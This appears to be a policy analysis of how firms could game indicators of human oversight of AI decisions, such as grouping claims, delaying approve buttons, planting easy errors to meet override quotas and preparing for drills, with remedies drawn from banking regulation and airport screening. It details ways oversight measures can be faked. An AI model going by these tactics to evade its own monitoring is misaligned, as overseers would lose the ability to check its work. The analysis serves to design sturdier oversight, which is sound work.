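Suppose an insurer's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and the regulator wants a person to review all of them. At 60 seconds each, the reviews take about 167 hours, so the insurer needs about 21 reviewers working eight hours a day. The insurer then groups similar claims in tens and counts each group as one decision. This leaves 1,000 decisions, which take about 17 hours to review, so two reviewers can do nearly all of the work. The indicator is still 100% and the average review still takes 60 seconds, but each claim now gets only six seconds. If a reviewer costs €50,000 a year, the insurer saves about €950,000 a year.

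Cigna's bulk denials are the closest precedent. A firm might also pass oversight to its customers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that much of the oversight of chatbots already falls to users, whom providers advise to check important information. A lender could similarly ask applicants to click "confirm" under an AI system's recommendation and record the click as a human decision.

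Grouping would be obvious, because the number of recorded decisions would fall by 90% while the insurer sent out as many letters and payments as before. Faster approvals would show up in the timestamps. Some firms would very likely dilute their reviews instead of hiring enough people, since mortgage servicers and Cigna both did. They are only moderately likely to do it by grouping, because a regulator could rule this out by defining a decision as one outcome for one person.

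Reviewers can also become less attentive when nobody is gaming the indicator. Bodkin and colleagues studied changes to open-source AI software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use in both early 2024 and 2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines on these changes fell to 46% of their earlier rate. Regular contributors were also submitting much more code, with a median increase of 183%, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had improved. Either way, a regulator who looked only at the share of changes reviewed would have seen no difference.

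The right share of work for people to review also differs between systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A common threshold of 35% would be too low for the first and unnecessarily high for the second. The firm using the second system would then have a fair excuse for treating some of its reviews as a formality.

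### Review time

A regulator might respond to quick approvals by requiring a minimum review time. The firm can then disable the "approve" button for the first 60 seconds, which costs almost nothing and does not require the reviewer to read anything. The closest precedent is nursing homes' payroll records, which also show whether staff were present but not whether they were paying attention. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to track how researchers spend their time, but acknowledge that it cannot measure mental effort.

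A reviewer can also open several files at once. Someone with ten files open can log 60 seconds on each in a single minute. Over an eight-hour shift, that person would log 4,800 reviews and 80 hours of review time, so two people could get through nearly all of the insurer's 10,000 claims in one shift without grouping any.

An auditor could detect overlapping reviews by adding up each reviewer's recorded time and comparing it with the length of the shift. Review times would also bunch just above 60 seconds and be no longer for thick files than for thin ones. Bunching is very likely, because Gujarat's auditors and Nvidia's engineers stayed just within their limits. Overlapping reviews are less certain, because they depend on software that a regulator could inspect.

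A minimum time might still do some good. A reviewer who has to wait a minute anyway may as well read the file.

### Override rate

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on security software, argues that if an operator never overrides a machine with a known error rate, the operator is not reviewing its output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

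Suppose the regulator requires firms to override at least 2% of recommendations, which is 200 of the insurer's 10,000 a day. The software makes 100 errors a day. The table shows three ways the insurer could respond.

| What reviewers do | Override rate | Real errors corrected | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 60 of the real errors and change nothing else | 0.6% | 60 | 40 |
| Correct all 100, then wrongly overturn 100 sound decisions to reach the quota | 2% | 100 | 100 |
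| Catch 200 easy errors that the firm planted, and miss all the real ones | 2% | 0 | 100 |

The first approach is the only one that fails the test, even though it is the only one that reduces errors. The software makes so few mistakes that even perfect reviewers could meet the quota only by adding enough errors to cancel out all the ones they correct. Better software would make the quota even harder to meet honestly.

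Planting errors takes little effort. The insurer could switch off an automatic check that catches impossible birth dates and let its reviewers correct the dates by hand, in a few seconds each. It would also have something close to an innocent explanation, because Ghanem recommends exposing reviewers to planted faults to keep them alert. If the rule counts any change as an override, the insurer doesn't need to plant errors, because reviewers can correct the spelling in 200 letters.

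The closest precedent may be the police officers Campbell described, who collected easy confessions to raise their clearance rate. Companies testing self-driving cars had the opposite incentive, to report few interventions, but they also decided which ones counted. If a firm managed its override rate, the rate would probably stay close to 2% on both busy and quiet days. Reviewers would mostly correct one trivial kind of error and change hardly anything else.

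Rates would very probably settle just above the minimum. It is much less certain that firms would plant errors, because no regulator has set such a minimum and planting errors would require several people to keep quiet about something that sounds bad when described. Firms are more likely to count spelling corrections, which is easier to defend.

### Reviewers per system

A firm can raise the number of reviewers per AI system by giving staff a new title, as Wells Fargo did with its affidavit signers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how employees such as operators, domain experts, developers and compliance officers can contribute to oversight. All may do useful work, but a firm short of reviewers could count every one, including a compliance officer who spends an hour a month on oversight.

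The firm can also reduce the number of systems it reports by grouping its agents. With four reviewers and 40 AI agents, it has one reviewer for every ten agents. If it registers the agents as eight systems of five, it has one reviewer for every two systems.

An auditor could find reviewers who never open a file, or whose duties and pay didn't change when their title did. If firms regrouped their systems, the number registered would fall while the number of decisions and the computing bill stayed the same. Firms would very likely give existing staff new titles. The short nursing shifts that followed the one-star rule suggest that firms would also bring in real reviewers, but only briefly. Firms are moderately likely to regroup systems, depending on how carefully the regulator defines a system.

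### RAND's coalition measures

Firms can most easily meet a minimum for human presence in decisive coalitions by changing the written procedure so that nothing happens without a clerk's signature, which puts a person in every minimal coalition. This indicator sounds harder to fake than one based on who looked at a decision, because it concerns who can settle the decision.

Whether the clerk has any power depends on what happens after a refusal. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), an economic theory paper, treats a voter as decisive if the voter's menu, the set of outcomes they can bring about, contains both yes and no. If the firm sends each refused case to another clerk until one signs, the outcome is yes whatever the first clerk does. The first clerk's menu then contains only yes, even though the procedure lists a human vote. A regulator could detect this by checking how often a refusal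 changed the final outcome.

Agenda control would be harder to see. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, an AI system picks five, and a panel of three people chooses one by majority vote. Every minimal coalition on the panel has two people, so the human share is 100%. But the AI system made 395 of the 399 rejections. Boudreaux thinks this influence would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options the AI left out. An auditor could detect it more easily with the full list of applicants, if the firm had kept it.

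The closest precedent is New York's hiring law, which also depends on a firm's own account of its procedure. Firms would very likely add signatures if that satisfied the rule, as mortgage servicers did. A move towards agenda control is only moderately likely to be a deliberate response to the threshold, because firms already have a good commercial reason to let software draw up shortlists.

### Ability to return to human operation

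Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Ghanem suggests related measures, such as how many planted faults people catch without AI and how long it takes to stop a system in an exercise.

Testing this requires a drill, which a firm can prepare for. Suppose each of the insurer's decisions takes 20 minutes without AI. A normal day's 10,000 decisions would take about 417 people, but a quiet Sunday's 500 would take 21, which is how many reviewers the insurer had before it started grouping claims. A firm that had kept those reviewers and could choose the date would pass the drill with 5% of the staff it would need on a normal day. A firm without enough reviewers could hire retired employees for the weekend.

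If firms know the date of a drill, some would very likely prepare for it instead of maintaining the ability it tests all year. There are strong precedents in banks' repo activity, air monitoring in American counties and Volkswagen's emissions tests. Drills would fall on quiet days, training and overtime would peak just before them, and staff would do worse in a surprise test a month later. Similarly, Bodkin and colleagues, who propose that auditors question AI researchers about their work, expect some researchers to cram and therefore recommend short notice.

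Workers' skills can also fade without the firm trying to manage the indicator. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A firm might therefore sincerely but wrongly report that it could go back to human operation.

### When firms would start

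Firms would begin to respond when a regulator announced a threshold, before it took effect, at least with lasting changes. A firm keeps the benefit of redefining its decisions or giving its staff new titles, so it has no reason to wait. Nursing homes had fewer days without any registered nurse after the government announced that such days would make them lose stars. Nvidia was offering China a redesigned chip about a month after the United States restricted the original.

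A firm gains nothing from a temporary change, such as hiring extra reviewers for a week, if that week's figures have no regulatory consequences. Banks just below a G-SIB boundary increased their year-end cuts only from about 2016, when the surcharges began to apply, although regulators had published the scoring method years earlier. A regulator should therefore expect firms to change their definitions before they start window-dressing.

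If the regulator announces the rule and then spends a year measuring normal practice to set the threshold, it will measure practice that firms have already adjusted. If each firm's threshold also depends on its own starting level, the firm has a reason to report a low one. Suppose a firm's review rate may not fall more than 20% below its starting level. A firm that reviews half of its decisions would have to keep reviewing at least 40%. If it leaves out reviews it could have counted and reports a starting level of 40%, it has to keep reviewing only 32%.

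Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on automation and human intervention in their research, but that neither has proposed a value at which these figures would trigger limits. The current figures may therefore be more trustworthy than those published after such a value is set. But investors and the public already read them, so the firms probably already face some pressure to make them look favorable.

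### What happens to early warning

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops and for research on the tipping points beyond which people lose critical influence. In lakes, climates and other systems that can change suddenly, slower recovery from disturbances and wider swings in measurements can be signs of an approaching tipping point, because both often occur as a system loses resilience.

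To see why these go together, let $d_t$ be the gap between a firm's real level of review in month $t$ and its usual level:

$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance, such as a resignation, and $a$ is the fraction of the old gap that remains after a month. If the disturbances have a variance of 1, the gap has a variance of $1/(1-a^2)$. A firm with spare staff might close half of any gap within a month, so that $a=0.5$ and the variance is 1.3. A firm that has let its skilled reviewers go might close only a tenth, so that $a=0.9$ and the variance is 5.3. Each month's gap also becomes a better predictor of the next, because the correlation between them equals $a$. If the firm reported its monthly figures honestly, a regulator could in principle notice the variance and correlation rising before the firm's oversight collapsed.

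Gaming removes both signals. In the threshold model, a firm pads its figure up to 10 as long as its true value is at least 6. The table shows what happens when the true value declines unevenly over eight quarters.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 12 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Reported value | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

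From the second quarter to the seventh, the true value moves between 6.5 and 10 while the reported value stays constant, so the variance of the reports is zero when it should be rising. In the eighth quarter padding is no longer worthwhile, so the firm stops padding and its reported value halves.

Real firms would miss their target by small amounts and report 10.1, then 10.3, then 10.0. These misses would hardly help the regulator, because a healthy firm that recovers quickly would also show small swings that couldn't be used to predict the next quarter's.

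The reports of a whole industry could also collapse together. Suppose 100 firms all report 10, while their true values are spread evenly between 6 and 10 and average 8. Then a new AI model comes out and every firm's true value drops by 3. Three quarters of the firms are now below 6 and report the truth, which averages 4.5. The other quarter still pad their values and report 10. The average true value has fallen from 8 to 5, but the average reported value has fallen further, from 10 to about 5.9, after a long period with no apparent change.

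An indicator that varies unnaturally little could be a warning sign of gaming, especially if it steadies just above a threshold. But a firm that hires a reviewer whenever its true value slips would report equally steady figures, so the regulator would still have to find out how the firm kept them steady.

We can be highly confident that padding to a fixed value would hide these signals, because this follows directly from how padding works. It is much less certain that there would be any signals to hide. The method needs long records with frequent measurements and a particular kind of tipping point, and nobody has shown that human oversight of AI has such a tipping point. The RAND model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition can settle everything, but this does not imply that firms would recover more slowly from disturbances as they approached it.

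### When a threshold would improve oversight

A threshold can increase real oversight if faking oversight costs firms more than providing it. If the costs of padding and improving in the earlier model were swapped, the firm that was 4 short of the threshold would pad by 1 and improve by 3, instead of padding by 3 and improving by 1.

Genuine review takes little staff time when a firm makes few decisions. A bank that makes 20 large business loans a day and spends 15 minutes reviewing each needs five hours, less than one person's workday. Faking the reviews would save it almost nothing, and a bad loan would cost the bank its own money. At the same pace, the insurer with 10,000 decisions a day would need 313 reviewers. Firms are therefore most likely to game the indicators when they make many decisions, each decision is worth little to them, and mistakes harm someone else.

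Faking is also harder when other people can see what is happening. Employees revealed much of what the public knows about robo-signing and Cigna's bulk denials, though only after the practices had become routine. But employees can report only what they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks. Company surveys of employees also have limits. METR (2026) reviewed a survey cited in an Anthropic risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

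Customers may be able to tell whether anyone read their file, for example if they can ask the reviewer about it, but few may try. Cigna counted on few customers appealing, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not complain because they don't know how or fear the consequences.

Some precedents are encouraging. Staffing at nursing homes improved overall after the one-star rule, despite the short shifts. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and trusted automation less. A threshold that made one person accountable for each decision might have the same effect. But Wells Fargo's signers were personally accountable too, and they had no time to read what they signed.

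## Rules that make indicators harder to manage

Firms find it easiest to game an indicator when they know which day it will be measured, where the boundary lies or which cases will be checked. Regulators can withhold some of that knowledge or make it less useful. Banking regulators have done the most to stop firms from exploiting the measurement date.

### Averaging over time

Briefly cutting derivatives in December helps a bank much less if the regulator uses an average instead of the year-end value. The table shows the difference for a bank that can cut its derivatives by 15% for five trading days at a time, in a year of 250 trading days.

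| What the regulator uses | Effect of one five-day cut in December | Trading days of cutting needed for the full 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 15% | 5 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 3.75% | 20 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 1.25% | 60 |
| Average of all trading days | 0.3% | 250 |

In the earlier example, a bank lowered its score from 234 to 228 with a December cut. Under a daily average, the same cut would lower the score by about 0.1 points. To lower it by the full 6 points, the bank would have to stay smaller all year, which is what the rule was for.

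The amendments that the Bank for International Settlements announced in October 2026 grew out of a 2024 consultation, in which the Basel Committee considered averages of daily, month-end and quarter-end values. The Committee favoured daily averages because they would remove any incentive to window-dress, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document* (2024). It was willing to accept less frequent data for indicators that banks find especially hard to report, according to a summary of the consultation by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2024).

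The Committee proposed to start on 1 January 2027, after a transition year in which banks would report both average and year-end figures. If a bank's average was much higher than its year-end value, supervisors could have considered using their discretion to move it to a higher band. The transition was meant to begin in January 2026, months before the final text existed. But reporting both figures would be useful elsewhere, because a regulator could compare them to see which firms to look at first.

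The Federal Reserve proposed its own averages in March 2026. It chose the frequency for each indicator based on how easily a bank could manage that indicator and how much the data would cost.

| Proposed average | Indicators | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Privately traded derivatives, trading and available-for-sale securities, assets and liabilities with other financial firms | Banks can change many of these positions quickly, and already keep much of the data daily |
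| Monthly | Level 3 assets, securities issued, assets held for clients, cross-border claims and liabilities | Some are hard for a bank to change for a day, and some are laborious to calculate |

Level 3 assets are difficult to sell and to value, so a bank can hardly get rid of them for a week. The value of the securities a bank has issued depends largely on its share price. Calculating cross-border claims is laborious because staff may have to work out by hand where each guarantor is. The Federal Reserve took comments on its proposal until 18 June 2026, and the proposal will not bind banks until the Board adopts a final rule.

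Only banks that are already G-SIBs would have to report these averages. Other large banks would average their four quarter-end values, because the Federal Reserve reasoned that they have less to gain from managing their figures and are less able to produce daily data. That seems reasonable for a bank far below the 130 points that make it a G-SIB. But a bank at 125 points that hopes to avoid the classification next year has a great deal to gain, as does one at 135 that hopes to escape it. The bank at 125 could still window-dress four times a year.

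The industry would prefer quarter-end averages for everyone. GFMA, IIF and ISDA told the Basel Committee that monthly averages would be about as difficult as daily ones for many banks, particularly groups with insurance subsidiaries or complicated foreign operations. They said banks could already report every quarter-end. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest American banks, opposed daily averages altogether but monthly averages only in some cases.

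In *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group, examined American data from 2018 to 2023 and saw no clear and compelling case that its members window-dress systematically. It pointed out that the Basel Committee's researchers had found window-dressing in only one of 13 indicators, and in only three of six years. But the researchers' main tests covered derivatives and repo, so they provide little evidence about most of the other indicators. The Forum also argued that frequent averaging would do nothing to reduce systemic risk.

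The cost of collecting the data is a fair objection, but averaging four quarter-end values is a poor compromise. European banks already shrink their repo at every quarter-end, so all four values would be unusually low. Monthly values are better, although some dealers also shrink their repo at month-ends.

Averaging would cost much less for human review, because an AI system that recommends decisions can log each one as it happens, so a firm needs no extra staff to work out a daily figure. But an average can hide bad days. If an insurer makes the same number of decisions every day and reviews 30% of them on weekdays but only 2% at weekends, its average is 22%, which passes a threshold of 20%. A regulator could ask for the average, the figure for the worst week and the figure for each day of the week.

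A long average also gives a late warning. Suppose a firm reviews half of its decisions from January through October and then stops. Its annual average at the end of December is still almost 42%. A four-week average would fall to zero by the end of November, but a firm could raise it by hiring temporary staff for four weeks. The regulator could use the annual figure to decide on penalties and the four-week figure only to decide where to send an inspector.

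### Smaller steps

The Federal Reserve proposed to reduce what a bank gains by crossing a boundary, which averaging does not change. It would divide each band of method 2, the stricter American score, into five. A bank's surcharge would then change by 0.1 percentage points every 20 points of score, instead of by 0.5 every 100. The table shows the effect on a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score close to JP Morgan's in the earlier example.

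| | Present bands | Proposed bands |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge at 732 points | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Surcharge at 729 points | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Capital saved by losing three points | $5 billion | $1 billion |

The incentive to cross any one boundary falls by 80%, but there are five times as many boundaries, and every bank is at most 20 points above the next boundary down.

The earlier threshold model shows how these two effects combine. A threshold worth €8 million led 40 firms to pad their figures by an average of two reviews per hundred, or 80 in total. Suppose the regulator replaces it with five thresholds worth €1.6 million each, far enough apart that no firm finds it worthwhile to skip one. Firms up to 1.8 below a threshold now pad. There are about 89 of them, and they pad by an average of only 0.9, so the total is still 80. But the largest error falls from 4 to 1.8, and the money firms waste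 on padding falls from about €107 million to €48 million. A regulator that introduces smaller steps should expect more firms to game the indicator, but by smaller amounts.

The proposal does not change the largest step. A bank that becomes a G-SIB at 130 points on the international score still goes from no surcharge to at least 1%. The Federal Reserve also kept the wide bands of the international score so that American banks would face the same bands as banks elsewhere.

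The drawback of small steps is that a bank's requirement changes more often and is harder to plan for. When the Federal Reserve designed the present bands in 2015, it made them wide so that modest changes in a bank's business would usually not change its surcharge.

A boundary that stays fixed while the economy grows can also lead to gaming. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose 18% in total, while their international scores, which compare each bank with the world's other large banks, fell 3%. The Federal Reserve thinks some of the rise in method 2 scores reflects growth and inflation rather than risk. It proposed dividing most of the score's coefficients by 1.2 and then adjusting them each year for American economic growth, so that inflation alone would not push a bank towards a boundary.

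Both changes would suit human oversight. A regulator could inspect 5% of firms that review 30% of their decisions, 15% of those that review 20% and 40% of those that review 5%, instead of inspecting every firm that reviews less than 20%. A firm at 19% would then have little reason to inflate its figure. Lawyers may object that a firm needs to know whether it is breaking the law, but an inspection is not a punishment, and tax authorities already audit some people more often than others. The regulator would also have to keep measuring reviews as a share of decisions. A fixed quota of 1,000 reviews a day would cover every decision at a firm that makes 1,000 a day, but only a tenth of them if AI lets the firm make 10,000.

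### Secret models and published models

A regulator could also hide the formula. The best-known debate about this is over stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement. A bank that knows the Fed's models can buy assets whose risk they underestimate.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, showed that secrecy can also deter a bank from holding an asset that the regulator would have been happy for it to hold, because the bank does not know how the regulator will treat the asset. Suppose a loan portfolio would earn a bank €5 million, and failing the test would cost it €30 million. The bank thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the secret model treats such loans harshly enough to make it fail. The expected loss is €7.5 million,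 so the bank does not lend, although the model would probably have let it pass. The regulator can reduce this caution by making the secret test easier, but Leitner and Williams found that revealing part of the model can still be better.

For years the Federal Reserve published its stress-test scenarios and a general description of its models but withheld the models' details. It said that banks that knew them could change their results without changing their risks, might all buy the same assets, and might copy the Fed's models instead of building their own. Banking associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed had to submit models with such large consequences for public comment.

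In October 2025 the Board proposed to publish the models and to ask for comments before making any important changes to them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, argued that outside criticism would improve the models and that banks could plan their capital better. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. He expected banks to fit their portfolios to the published models, and the Board to update the models more slowly when new risks appeared. On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its changes to make the test more transparent.

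It is too early to know who was right. Nvidia's chips suggest that firms respond quickly and exactly to published limits, which favours Barr's view. But a chip limit is only one or two numbers, while a large bank would have to rearrange thousands of loans to exploit a flaw in a loss model. Outsiders can also now look for the same flaw. Barr's point about speed is more worrying, because a published model becomes easier to exploit the longer it stays unchanged.

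For human oversight, the regulator should publish what counts as a decision and what a reviewer has to do, but it can keep secret which week it will examine and which files it will read. A firm cannot comply with a secret duty, and courts would probably not enforce one. A firm that had to guess its duties might also give every file a quick look in case that was what the regulator wanted. Hiding the week and the choice of files does not leave an honest firm unsure how to behave. The surprise measurements in Gujarat worked this way, since the pollution limits were public and only the timing was secret.

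### Hidden test cases

Airports test whether screeners are paying attention more directly, through *threat image projection*, in which software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. The screener, who does not know which bags are tests, either reports the object or lets the bag through. The software then tells the screener that it was a test and records the result. This gives supervisors a detection rate for each screener without sending anyone through the airport with a fake bomb.

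Airports need such tests because screeners can look busy while missing many dangerous objects. The US General Accounting Office told Congress in 2000 that screeners had missed 13% of the dangerous objects government testers carried in 1978, and 20% in 1987. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators knew the procedures well, so ordinary smugglers would presumably do worse. The share of bags screened was close to 100% throughout, so nobody could have learned about these failures from it.

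People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of a good AI system are also looking for something rare, because most of what they see is correct.

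A regulator could plant wrong recommendations among those that an insurer's 21 reviewers check. Twenty a day would be 0.2% of the insurer's 10,000 daily decisions and would give each reviewer about 240 tests a year. If a reviewer caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who approves everything after two seconds and catches almost none.

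This *catch rate* is a much closer measure of control than the override rate. In the previous section, an insurer reached a 2% override rate by planting easy errors of its own. The insurer could not do that here, because the regulator chooses the errors and leaves them out of the override rate.

The catch rate is still not enough on its own. A reviewer who rejected half of all recommendations at random would catch half of the planted errors, but would also refuse thousands of valid claims. The regulator therefore also has to check how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations. It can do this by having an expert reread a random sample of the files they changed.

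The tests only work if nobody can recognise them. An invented claimant with no medical history would stand out, and a firm could write software to flag such files for its reviewers, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests. One solution is to take old cases in which the AI was wrong, change the names and dates, and put them back into the queue. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. If most are impossible birth dates, reviewers could catch nearly all of them and still miss many real errors.

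The regulator has to make sure that a missed test is removed before the firm sends a letter or makes a payment because of it. A similar concern arose in airport screening. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the government had switched off threat image projection after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because it feared that screeners would mistake a projected bomb for a real one and cause panic. The government later brought the system back with more images.

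Planting many errors would also distort the result. If reviewers found an error in every tenth file, they would probably pay more attention than when errors are rare, and the measured catch rate would be too high. Planting 20 a day would raise the number of errors in the insurer's files from 100 to 120, which is unlikely to make much difference. A regulator that wanted to improve oversight as well as measure it might plant more to keep reviewers attentive.

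### Several measures, each with an expiry date

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that every measure used to oversee AI eventually loses its value because developers and their models adapt to it. They propose that regulators both use several measures that constrain one another and inspect the measures themselves. Each major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still worked.

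A hiring system, for instance, would get separate scores for how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold up with new kinds of applicants. Developers often cannot improve one of these without worsening another, and a combined score would hide that.

Measures constrain each other best when one can be calculated from the others. If the insurer reports a 60-second review of every decision, which would take 21 reviewers, but its payroll shows two, then at least one of the figures for review time, number of decisions and number of reviewers is false or means something different from what the regulator thought. To make all three agree, the insurer has to pay 21 people to sit in front of the files, and it then saves little by telling them not to read. The catch rate would show whether they read the files.

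Adding measures would help much less if an insurer could improve them all with one trick. If it grouped claims, for example, its review share, review time and payroll would remain consistent with one another. At least one measure should therefore not depend on how the insurer defines a decision.

Using several measures costs more, since somebody has to collect and check every figure. It also produces more false alarms. If an honest firm has a 5% chance of failing each of five unrelated tests, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Requiring firms to pass all five would punish many honest ones, while averaging the five would let a dishonest firm raise its score by improving whichever measure was easiest to improve. It is probably better to inspect a firm when its measures disagree and base any penalty on what the inspector finds.

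Another objection is that using several measures can leave nobody responsible. If one office watches review times, another watches complaints and a third runs the hidden tests, each can see a slightly odd figure and assume the others would have noticed anything serious. Gasser and colleagues want several evaluators with different incentives, so that a firm cannot win over all of them. That makes sense for collecting evidence, but one named office should have the duty to act when the evidence conflicts.

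A measure may be becoming less useful if scores suddenly approach the maximum, the differences between the best systems shrink, or results improve on the test but not in use. These signs are worth watching for, but the first two would also appear if every firm had really improved.

Their claim that measures inevitably decay also goes further than anything Goodhart wrote, and some measures do last. A catch rate based on fresh, realistic errors should hold up better than a fixed list of questions, because the easiest way to get a high catch rate is to find errors. An expiry date is still useful for measures that do decay, since officials who have built a system around a number seldom abandon it voluntarily.

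Replacing measures also makes slow deterioration harder to see, because the new series cannot be compared with the old one. The regulator could reduce this problem by collecting the old figure for another year without acting on it. That would also reveal some of the gaming, as the closure of American air monitors did. If a firm's review share fell from 20% to 12% as soon as nobody acted on it, the regulator would learn roughly how much the threshold had added, but it would still have to find out whether the extra reviews had been real.

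### Outside assessors who stay

An assessor who works at a firm every day sees more than what the firm prepares for occasional inspectors. The assessor can observe quiet days, such as Sundays, and informally ask reviewers how long files take.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

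OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed area of work and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In both cases, the company therefore keeps some control over what the public reads. Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a report might otherwise reveal a security weakness or a trade secret. But a company near a threshold might consider its review figures confidential. An agreement could prevent this by listing in advance the figures the company may never redact, and by letting a third party see the full text and report how much was redacted. Neither company faces such a threshold yet, so these arrangements are untested under that pressure.

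The comparison with bank examiners is only partly reassuring. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine the bank, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. Even examiners with legal powers can miss gaming. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners inside Wells Fargo while employees trying to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The agency's own 2017 review found that examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive plans, but had not made the bank establish the cause. Assessors who spend years in one company may come to trust its explanations, so it would be sensible to move them between companies every few years.

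Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and their agreement puts into practice the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

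If the companies also pay the auditors and can replace them, they will have the kind of relationship that led auditors in Gujarat to invent readings. The remedy there was to pay auditors from a central fund, assign them at random and make surprise checks on their work. The fund and the checks would be easy to copy, since the six companies could pay into a fund and a second team could repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the skills to audit a leading AI company, and one of them, METR, already has people inside two of the six.
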